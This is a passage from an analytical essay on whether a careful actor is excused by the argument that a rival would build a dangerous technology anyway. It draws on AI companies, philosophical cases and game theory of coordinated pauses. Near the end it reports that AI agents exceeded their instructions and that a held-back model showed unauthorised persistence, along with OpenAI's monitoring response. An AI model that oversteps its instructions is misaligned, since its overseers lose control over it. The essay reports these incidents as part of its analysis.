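If the careful company joins, somebody will certainly build the technology. Half the time the careful company leads, with a 5% risk of disaster. The other half, the rival leads, and the added pressure raises its risk from 20% to 25%. The overall risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20% × *r*, where *r* is the chance that the rival goes ahead, so staying out is safer whenever *r* is below 0.75. A company that is four times as safe as its rival should therefore stay out even if it thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival will go ahead. If the rival is certain to go ahead,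 joining reduces the risk by only five percentage points, from 20% to 15%.

With the other numbers fixed, the comparison depends on how joining changes the risk when the rival leads. If the race to the top works and lowers that risk from 25% to 15%, joining gives an overall risk of 10% and is safer than staying out whenever *r* is above 0.5. If competition instead raises it to 35%, joining gives an overall risk of 20%, which is no safer than staying out even if *r* is 1. Amodei and his critics disagree about how Anthropic affects its rivals' risk, and nobody has measured that effect.

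In 2021 OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already building large models, so Anthropic's founders could reasonably put *r* close to 1. OpenAI's founders had less reason to do so in 2015, when far fewer people were trying to build general AI. By starting OpenAI, they also made it more certain that anyone who considered the same question later would have a rival. Anthropic's founders did, and that rival had also set out to be careful.

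The calculation leaves out the technology's benefits, which would favour joining if the rival might otherwise never build it. It also leaves out timing. If the careful company's arrival brings the technology forward by two years, everyone has two years less to prepare.

### Does joining speed up the race?

If the extra haste adds five percentage points to the risk whoever leads, joining brings the risk to 20%, which is no better than staying out, even when the rival is certain to go ahead. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, so the disagreement is about how much. Mowshowitz contends that Anthropic leads others both to race towards superintelligence and to adopt its safety practices, and that those practices are "woefully inadequate" for what it is building. If he is right, the practices that others adopt address only part of the danger Anthropic is spreading.

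CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. That lead will probably be less than a month, which leaves little time for research and is a small gain for years of acceleration. Amodei describes the strategy differently, denying that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

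Anthropic can reply that its absence would not have slowed the field much. It had a working chatbot in 2022 and by its own account held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set one off anyway. This is a fair example of displacement, but Anthropic was small then. By 2026 it was one of the leaders, and it claims to influence its competitors' safety practices, so it is hard to believe that it does not also influence their speed.

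### One concession at a time

Once a scrupulous company joins, it repeatedly has to choose between making a concession and falling behind. The displacement argument can justify each concession, even if together they remove the whole benefit of joining.

In the same example, the risk is 5% when the careful company leads and 25% when the rival does. Suppose that each concession adds two percentage points to the careful company's own risk, and that refusing it would cut the company's chance of leading from 50% to 40%. If the company refuses the first concession, the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%. Conceding is safer, because the overall risk is then 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 25% = 16%.

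The same is true of the second through fifth concessions. After the fifth, the company's own risk has tripled to 15% and the overall risk is 20%, the same as if the company had stayed out and a rival had been certain to go ahead alone. The company is still more careful than its rival, and each decision was correct given the options it had.

The company can avoid this by comparing each concession with not taking part, and by fixing in advance a level of risk at which it would stop. The 2023 pledge was an attempt to set such a limit. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But people who have spent years and billions of dollars on a project will find it hard to reach that conclusion, especially if they didn't agree on a test beforehand.

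### Are the scruples wearing away?

Commercial pressure can change a company without anyone deciding to abandon its principles. Investors expect growth and employees own shares. People with the strongest doubts may also leave, and those who remain are then more comfortable with the work. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he accused AI companies of rushing recklessly to build superintelligent models that improve themselves. Yet *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key employees still at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry may be racing towards catastrophe.

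On 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, but also a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. They cannot all want the same remedy, and some have interests of their own.

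Anthropic announced February's change and explained it at length, so the word "quietly" does not fit. It fits November better, when the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, and Zinner found no other announcement.

There is also evidence that Anthropic has kept its scruples. A scrupulous actor, by definition, accepts real losses, and Anthropic did so when it refused the Pentagon's terms and when it delayed training its next model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits it with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, though he still finds its safety culture inadequate. So the improvement premise has not clearly failed at Anthropic, but the record doesn't establish it either. A company can be the best of the available developers and still leave the world in more danger than if it had never started.

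### What would show that they had gone?

An outsider can't observe scruples directly, but some conduct would be hard to explain if a company still had them.

The most obvious is lowering a safeguard already in place because a rival has lowered its own. Anthropic has so far weakened only promises about the future. Another is a habit of redefining thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research three times in 2026, in February, April and July. It says the threshold has been hard to define, and METR's uncertainty supports this. But the company now says it has met the threshold, so another change that made it harder to reach would be hard to excuse.

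Anthropic's risk reports offer a further test. Its policy requires it to explain how it compares with its rivals and get approval from its board and the Trust when it judges that the industry as a whole poses a high risk and it justifies going ahead largely by its rivals' carelessness. Using this procedure once, with detailed reasons, would be consistent with being scrupulous, but if every report relied on it, Anthropic would be basing its standards on those of its least careful rival.

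Failing to slow down would be worse if the company had a clear lead, because it could no longer blame a rival. For the same reason, an embryo laboratory that had always blamed its haste on a competitor should be willing to wait if that competitor went bankrupt.

A company's lobbying also helps show whether it follows its own reasoning. If it weakens its promises because its rivals have made none, it ought to welcome laws that bind them all. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less for regulation than its own reasoning required. In October Mowshowitz judged that a draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November Amodei wanted any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

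In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the AI safety institute MIRI, does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it. By that standard, Anthropic's efforts to get everyone to slow down matter at least as much as the safety of its own models.

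## Is it an excuse that someone else would do it?

An actor usually can't be certain that a rival would take its place, because that depends on staff, money and head starts. If it did know that somebody worse would replace it, that might make taking part permissible, or even a duty, or it might make no moral difference.

Philosophers often discuss this question through an example by Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a 1973 book written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses,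 the post will certainly go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the work along faster. He is offering George the post partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare. If George accepts, his family will be better off and work on the weapons will go more slowly, so a utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, and he objects that utilitarians must find it obvious.

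The verdict relies on what Williams calls negative responsibility. If all that matters is how the world turns out, people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then have to answer for the keen chemist's research as if it were his own. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, an idea he connects closely with integrity. A person with integrity acts from their own commitments. If George must drop his opposition to these weapons whenever someone else's enthusiasm makes that useful, other people's plans determine how he lives.

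Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In his second example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, and offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. Jim would save nineteen lives by accepting, and the villagers are begging him to do it. If George accepts his job, the only benefit to anyone outside his family is a slower weapons programme.

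### Clean hands

Someone who refuses for the sake of integrity may only be keeping their own hands clean while others suffer. Williams considers this charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness", which people might bring against Jim if he refused, and replies that it assumes what it needs to prove. It treats Jim's reluctance to shoot as an unpleasant feeling, which would count for little beside the villagers' lives. But Jim may be reluctant because he thinks shooting would be wrong. He may be mistaken, but calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is. The charge has less force against George, because his feelings are a larger part of what is at stake.

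In his 1975 paper on the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", the philosopher Jonathan Glover found this reply too generous to those who refuse. He points out that people can overrule a moral feeling and remain themselves. Someone disgusted by experiments on animals may think about what medicine gains from them and decide that the disgust was excessive. People also can't easily tell moral feelings from other kinds. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt.

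Glover compares people who are too attached to their own virtue with an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to it too, she kicks them away and shouts that it is hers, and the onion breaks.

The comparison suits Jim better than George, because nineteen people in front of Jim will die for the sake of his integrity if he refuses. Nobody can say whether anyone will suffer if George refuses, or who. Glover also objects that the appeal to integrity assumes a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, which he doubts. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it won't persuade anyone who is confident that the difference exists.

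His distinction between judging people and judging their actions is more useful. Many people admire Joseph Rotblat for leaving the atomic bomb project, although his departure had no visible effect on it. They can admire the character he showed in leaving without concluding that refusing is always right.

### What a refusal can still change

If taken at face value, this excuse would permit almost anything. Glover notes that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But people who judge actions by their consequences find the excuse hard to refute.

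The usual reply is "What if everyone did that?" Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the answer depends on how one describes the action. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if every qualified scientist took such a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the world would have no more weapons scientists than before. Applying the test without considering what others will actually do can be disastrous, for example if one state disarmed because it would be good if all states did.

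Sometimes the excuse is false. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing a single bean, yet the village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm.

This argument doesn't defeat George's excuse. A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the village, unless another bandit is waiting to go in his place, whereas someone else would take George's job if he refused it. Glover's principle does apply when displacement is partial, so an embryo laboratory can't use its competitor as an excuse for treating families whom the competitor would never have treated.

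Glover thinks side effects offer a more promising answer to George's case. A chemist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the replacement might never have considered. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among scientists, whereas an applicant who was turned down would only complain about the shortage of jobs. The chemist who refuses can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting the job in order to do it slowly would mean years of pretence, and the habit of lying may spread to the chemist's private life.

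These effects can be decisive, but they need not be. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, in much the same position as George. For such a person, the consequences may favour taking the job. A famous scientist or a leading company has more influence and therefore less of an excuse.

### When everyone has the same excuse

George's competitor wants the job for his own reasons. Suppose instead that ten chemists could do the work, all of them dislike it, and each would accept only because one of the others would if he refused. Each could then truthfully say that someone else would do it, but only because the other nine are relying on the same excuse. If all ten refused, the laboratory would have nobody to hire.

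Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, offers a way to criticise people who make this excuse. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made the man worse off, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

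For the chemists, that group includes all ten, since the work goes ahead if even one is willing. George's case may be different. If he takes the job only to keep his competitor out, and nobody else could do it, the research happens because the competitor is willing, since George would otherwise refuse too. By Parfit's test, George then escapes the charge that the ten chemists face.

The test gives an awkward result if the laboratory's owners are included. They could have prevented the harm on their own, so the smallest group would include only them and none of the chemists.

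Parfit later withdrew the claim for other reasons. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he distinguished what a person should do given all the facts from what they should do given what they have reason to believe. In the first sense, the two killers act wrongly together, but neither acts wrongly individually. In the second, ordinary sense, each acts wrongly if he has reason to think his shot will shorten the victim's life. He now thought the effects of single acts were enough to explain such cases.

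Under the later view, the chemists still bear some responsibility, because they can seldom be certain what the others will do. Suppose the weapon would cause harm of 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the other nine will all refuse. One chemist's refusal then prevents an expected harm of 50. In the other 95% of cases, somebody keener takes over and adds 40 to the harm, which is an expected harm of 38. If losing the salary harms the chemist's family by 10, refusing is better by 2. If the chance that the others all refuse is only 4%, refusing is worse. A chemist who treats a 95% chance of being replaced as a certainty will therefore sometimes make the wrong choice.

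Parfit adds that if the two killers had agreed in advance to shoot, each would have acted wrongly by agreeing, because agreeing made the other more likely to shoot. A company can have a similar effect without any agreement if it lets its rivals know that it will take any contract they refuse. They then have less reason to refuse, so the company helps create the certainty that it later cites as an excuse.

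*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a chapter that rejects Parfit's appeal to groups, suggests that in such cases people's intentions separate wrong acts from permissible ones. George, who would take the job to slow the research down, would then differ from a chemist who takes it for the money. This matches what many people feel, but an outsider who sees both go to the same laboratory can't easily tell which is which.

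### Harmful jobs and good causes

MacAskill's 2013 paper on replaceability goes further than excusing George, arguing that a morally controversial career is often better than a blameless one if it pays more and the person gives much of the money away.

One example is an engineer at a petrochemical company who donates to charity. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and the company would emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Since emissions harm everybody slightly, nobody is worse off for her taking it, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people would all ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. Speculating on wheat is harder to defend, because a different trader would harm different people. MacAskill would still allow it if the trader did less harm than her replacement, or if the good her donations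 did far outweighed the harm she foresaw but did not intend.

MacAskill sets some of the argument's limits himself. It concerns what someone who wants to help others has most reason to do, and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, but replies that many young people have no such deep commitment against the careers open to them. He also warns that people in jobs they hate may burn out or adopt their colleagues' values. He refuses to defend "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing and child trafficking. Others can fill those jobs too, so replaceability alone evidently doesn't make a career acceptable.

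The paper's hardest case for critics is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis. He used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Almost everyone admires him for it, but his defence depends on the lives he saved. A manager who ran the same factories just as badly and kept the profits could also truthfully say that a replacement would have made more ammunition, and few people would admire him.

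### Wronging people without changing their fate

In 2014, police in Hong Kong used British-made tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument.

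Christensen first doubts that sellers know, as they claim, that their sales make no difference. They would have to find out how much other suppliers could provide, when and at what price. The price matters because a cheaper sale leaves a regime with money for more weapons. In 2015 Britain issued a licence that let one company sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. A government that sets no limit on the quantity sold can hardly claim to know that the sales make no difference.

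Christensen argues that even if the regime ends up with exactly the same weapons, its victims may be worse off. They can reasonably take a sale as a sign that the seller cares little what happens to them, and this insult is a harm in itself. Offers insult them too, and although one country's sale replaces another's, its offer only adds to the others. If five governments offer tear gas, the protesters are insulted five times, even if only one government sells it.

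Christensen accepts that enough good could outweigh the insult. The insult is also slight compared with being gassed, and victims who never hear of a sale can't feel insulted by it. Christensen replies that the arms trade needs openness for other reasons, such as preventing corruption. That is true, but it makes the insult look like a minor part of what is wrong with the sale.

Christensen also sketches the objection that the seller treats other people's misfortune as an opportunity to make money, which seems closer to the main problem. In the philosopher Victor Tadros's version of Jim's story, the soldier is going to kill only one villager, but will give Jim some jellybeans if Jim does it instead. The villager dies either way, and it is still surely wrong for Jim to shoot. Christensen notes that Jim would intend the death, whereas an arms dealer may not care what happens to the weapons after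 the sale. But the two versions of Jim's story differ mainly in what is gained by taking part. Saving nineteen lives gives Jim a reason to shoot, but neither the jellybeans nor the fact that the soldier would otherwise do it gives him one.

### Should anyone design weapons?

John Forge, an Australian philosopher of science, thinks nobody should design weapons. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he argues that it is wrong to provide new means of harming people without good reason to believe that they will prevent at least as much harm as they cause. He thinks a designer can never have such a reason, because designs outlast the emergencies that prompted them. Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, but the Soviet Union later used tanks of the same design against protesters in East Germany in 1953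 and in Hungary in 1956.

Forge was less strict in 2007. In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, he would have let scientists design weapons while their country faced an immediate threat, provided they kept legal control of the designs and the remaining weapons were destroyed afterwards. He admitted that this might sound utopian.

Jai Galliott, who has worked on autonomous weapons for military forces, replies that refusing to build such weapons also harms people. States will go on using force, and responsible manufacturers are in the best position to foresee the dangers and build in limits. If they withdraw, a less reputable company may do the work, and correcting its mistakes afterwards will be costly. Galliott suggests that a weapon could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort a strike that a person had ordered. If the people able to build such a weapon refuse on principle, patients it would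 have saved may die.

Forge answers that nobody is to blame for failing to prevent harm. His answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing that Glover doubted, and it would have to excuse a designer who could easily have protected a hospital. Galliott goes too far in the other direction, suggesting that it may be wrong for designers to refuse work that the public has approved. George would then have no right to refuse on grounds of conscience. But Galliott is right that designers must justify a refusal when it has foreseeable victims, and Forge is right that they can't rely on their safeguards once others have the design.

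### Gentler wrongs and more careful work

Forge and Galliott disagree mainly about whether designing weapons is wrong in the first place, and the strength of the excuse depends on the answer. A torturer who causes less pain than a colleague would and a surgeon who takes over an operation from a careless colleague can both truthfully say that somebody worse would otherwise have done it. But only the torturer needs an excuse, because torture is still wrong when done more gently, whereas the operation was permissible to begin with.

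One can usually tell whether the risk of displacement is an excuse or a legitimate reason by imagining that the rival has disappeared. If the work would still be acceptable, with the same safeguards and for the same purpose, the risk only adds a reason to do it. That reason can be strong, as when an embryologist would catch more errors than her replacement. Taking the job is seldom a duty, because she might do as much good elsewhere, but it comes closer to one if hardly anyone else could do the work.

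If the work would be wrong without the rival, the fact that the rival would do it instead rarely makes it permissible by itself. It did for Jim, and perhaps for Schindler, because taking part saved many people who would otherwise have died. A slightly less painful torture, or a weapon that arrives six months later, is a much smaller gain. The torture victim also still has a complaint against the torturer, and it is a poor answer to say that another man would have hurt the victim more.

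The case for the parallel approach therefore depends on the displacement argument much less than its defenders sometimes suppose. If editing embryos to prevent a serious disease is acceptable once doctors can show that it is safe, a careful laboratory is right to do the research and work on the ethics as it goes. A reckless competitor gives it an extra reason to continue but doesn't determine what counts as safe. Suppose parents may accept at most a 1% risk of serious harm to a child. A laboratory that implants embryos at a 5% risk, because its rival would do so at 20%, is still doing wrong. The child it harms is probably not the one the rival would have harmed, so that child doesn't benefit from the laboratory's lower risk.

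People who disagree about embryo editing will also disagree about which kind of case this is. Smith and Hunt, who want a moratorium, would see even the careful clinic as doing something wrong, though with less harm. The rival's existence can't settle that dispute. The staff have to decide whether the treatment would be acceptable if there were no rival. If their ethicists conclude that it would not, the staff can't cite the rival to overrule them, because then no finding could stop the work as long as a competitor existed.

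### A weapon that recognises the Red Cross

Galliott's suggestion is a hard test of this distinction. Suppose an army wants an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One company would build it to recognise the Red Cross and hold its fire. If that company refuses the work, a rival will certainly build the weapon without this safeguard.

Some opponents of such weapons say that letting a machine decide who dies crosses a moral line. If they are right, the company would still be doing wrong, even if more gently, because its machine would choose whom to kill. Others object, as Amodei broadly did, that machines are still too unreliable, for instance at telling soldiers from civilians. If that is the only objection, a good enough machine would overcome it, and the company could be doing a permissible thing more carefully. But the machine would have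 to meet the standard that the laws of war set for any attack, not just be better than the rival's version.

The benefit is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the rival's weapon would hit a protected site in 10 of every 1,000 strikes and the careful company's in only 2. If the army carries out 1,000 strikes either way, the safeguard spares eight sites. But if commanders trust the careful version more and use it five times as often, it hits ten protected sites, the same number as the rival's, and kills more people everywhere else. Galliott himself expects autonomous weapons to make states more willing to intervene in humanitarian crises, though he regards that as an advantage. An army could also reverse the safeguard, using software designed to find and avoid red crosses to attack them instead. Forge pointed out in 2007 that an attacker who wants to hit a hospital, and not the bridge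 beside it, will also prefer an accurate bomb.

Besides building the weapon or refusing, the company could build only the part that aborts a strike, for weapons whose targets people choose, and offer the same part to its rival. Forge would still object to any share in weapons research, but someone who objects only to machines choosing targets could do this without an excuse. If the rival won't fit the part, patients may die because the careful company refused to build the weapon, and the company should admit that. Its position would then be more like George's than Jim's, since nobody can promise that building the weapon would save more people than it killed.

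## Can the others be brought to wait too?

A company that offers its safety device to a rival is trying to change what the rival does. Under the rival premise, the rival's behavior is fixed, so a scrupulous actor can only go ahead or stand aside. Often it could also try conditional restraint, which means holding back only as long as others do, rather than unilateral restraint, which means holding back whatever they do. The biologists of 1974 held back together and their pause lasted, whereas Google gave up Project Maven alone and other contractors took over.

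Whether conditional restraint can work depends largely on what an actor would gain by going ahead while the others waited.

### Two laboratories, two games

Suppose the embryo laboratory and its competitor must each decide whether to wait two years or go ahead now. The first number in each cell of the table is how good the outcome is for the laboratory, and the second is how good it is for the competitor.

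| Prisoner's dilemma | Competitor waits | Competitor goes ahead |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Laboratory waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Laboratory goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the competitor waits, the laboratory gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by waiting. If the competitor goes ahead, the laboratory gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by waiting. The laboratory does better by going ahead in both cases, and the competitor can reason the same way. So both go ahead and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

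Now suppose going ahead alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a clinic that treated patients so early would face lawsuits and lose the public's trust.

| Stag hunt | Competitor waits | Competitor goes ahead |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Laboratory waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Laboratory goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Here the laboratory does best to wait if its competitor waits and to go ahead if its competitor does, so each one's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

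If the laboratory thinks there is a 60% chance that the competitor will wait, waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and going ahead is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. At 40%, waiting is worth 1.2 and going ahead 1.4. So if each thinks the other has only a 40% chance of waiting, both go ahead. The rival premise is then true, but only because both believed it, and each now has evidence that it was right about the other.

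Extra rivals make waiting harder to justify. Suppose that a single defector removes the benefit of waiting for everyone else, and that each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting. The chance that they all wait is 53% with six rivals and 48% with seven. Since waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%, adding the seventh rival is enough to make the laboratory go ahead.

### When a promise is enough

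In a stag hunt, a laboratory that promises to wait if its competitor waits will want to keep that promise. The promise alone proves little, because a laboratory that secretly meant to go ahead would make it too. That laboratory would get 2 instead of 1 if its competitor believed the promise. But if each can check that the other has stopped, neither has a reason to start again.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that sees its competitor waiting can get 4 points by going ahead, so checking is not enough without a penalty. If the penalty is more than 1 point, going ahead alone is worth less than the 3 points from waiting together, and going ahead together is worth less than the 0 points from waiting alone. Waiting is then best whatever the other laboratory does. If inspectors catch only one offender in five, the penalty has to be more than 5 points.

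Rivals can sometimes impose the penalty themselves. Suppose two laboratories face the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each resumes work permanently once it catches the other cheating. A laboratory caught after one month gains 1 and then loses 2 in every later month. If its rival takes six months to notice, it gains 6 and comes out behind only if the race continues for more than three months after that. Quick inspections therefore help even when rivals impose the penalty. They help much less if a few months' head start decides the contest, as some people expect with superintelligence, because the rival may never get a chance to retaliate.

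*Against racing to AGI* denies that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, and some of what the companies say fits a stag hunt better, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. In a 2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes this statement and notes that it covers the company's most lucrative products. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

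None of this shows which game the companies are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, too, both players would rather both wait than race, so a company that intended to cheat could sincerely say that everyone would be better off waiting. The employees' statement also did not commit any of their companies to wait.

### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow, which is how a stag hunt fails. But companies that simply wanted to win would have ignored the letter too, since nobody could check on them or punish them.

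Later that year Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause that left out some countries would move the work to places with laxer rules. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to leave first, and others to carry on illegally at home. This is the displacement argument applied to countries. It is strongest against a pause that lasts for years, because few people would emigrate to avoid a six-month pause, and although a few engineers can move within weeks, a data centre full of advanced chips takes much longer to replace.

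Others wanted to save a short pause for when it would do the most good. The blogger Scott Alexander called this a "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought* (2023). If careful developers are a year ahead, they can stop for most of a year without being overtaken. They should do so when models are advanced enough to teach researchers about dangerous systems but not yet too dangerous to study. Amodei later took a similar view of when extra time is useful.

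How long such a pause can last depends on who takes part. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate from November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The American leaders are usually only a few months apart, so one of them acting alone could pause for at most a few months before a rival caught up. If they all stopped together, they could pause for six months or more before Chinese models caught up.

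### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for "pacing" AI development, which means slowing it enough for safety work to keep up without halting it. Amodei describes three steps, which can happen in any order. In the first, each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

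Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require them of its competitors. This was a sensible place to start because a company that admits evaluators gives up some privacy but does not fall far behind if its rivals refuse. Having evaluators inside also makes any later promise to slow down easier to believe.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied almost at once that the evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably. In the second essay, Amodei reported that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

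One company made a commitment alone and its main rival promised to match it, which is good evidence that rivals' conduct isn't fixed. But Altman's promise covered the evaluators, and he agreed only in general terms that the industry should slow down. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories. Siddiqui (2026) reported this in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* and warned that the competitors might struggle to agree.

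### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: a security incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

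Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement. That is a large difference, because a racing driver who slows down can rely on officials to punish anyone who overtakes.

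In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume only when it was confident of having "additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

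OpenAI slowed down at a bad time commercially. 刘 reports that its revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. This makes it harder to argue that the delays cost OpenAI nothing. But OpenAI was worried about what its own models might do, much as the biologists at Asilomar worried about accidents in their own laboratories. A company in that position may do better to wait, whatever its rivals do. The delays show that a company will sometimes stop alone when it fears its own product, which is different from stopping because of a danger that the whole industry creates.

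### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

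Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models, to limit how fast AI can improve AI. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait longer, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed a model anyway, and by its own account nothing had gone wrong. This is better evidence of unilateral restraint than OpenAI's delays, although the restraint may be slight. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped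 its research, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November and make up most of the lost time.

The 14-day wait may achieve more, because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians with wide ranges.

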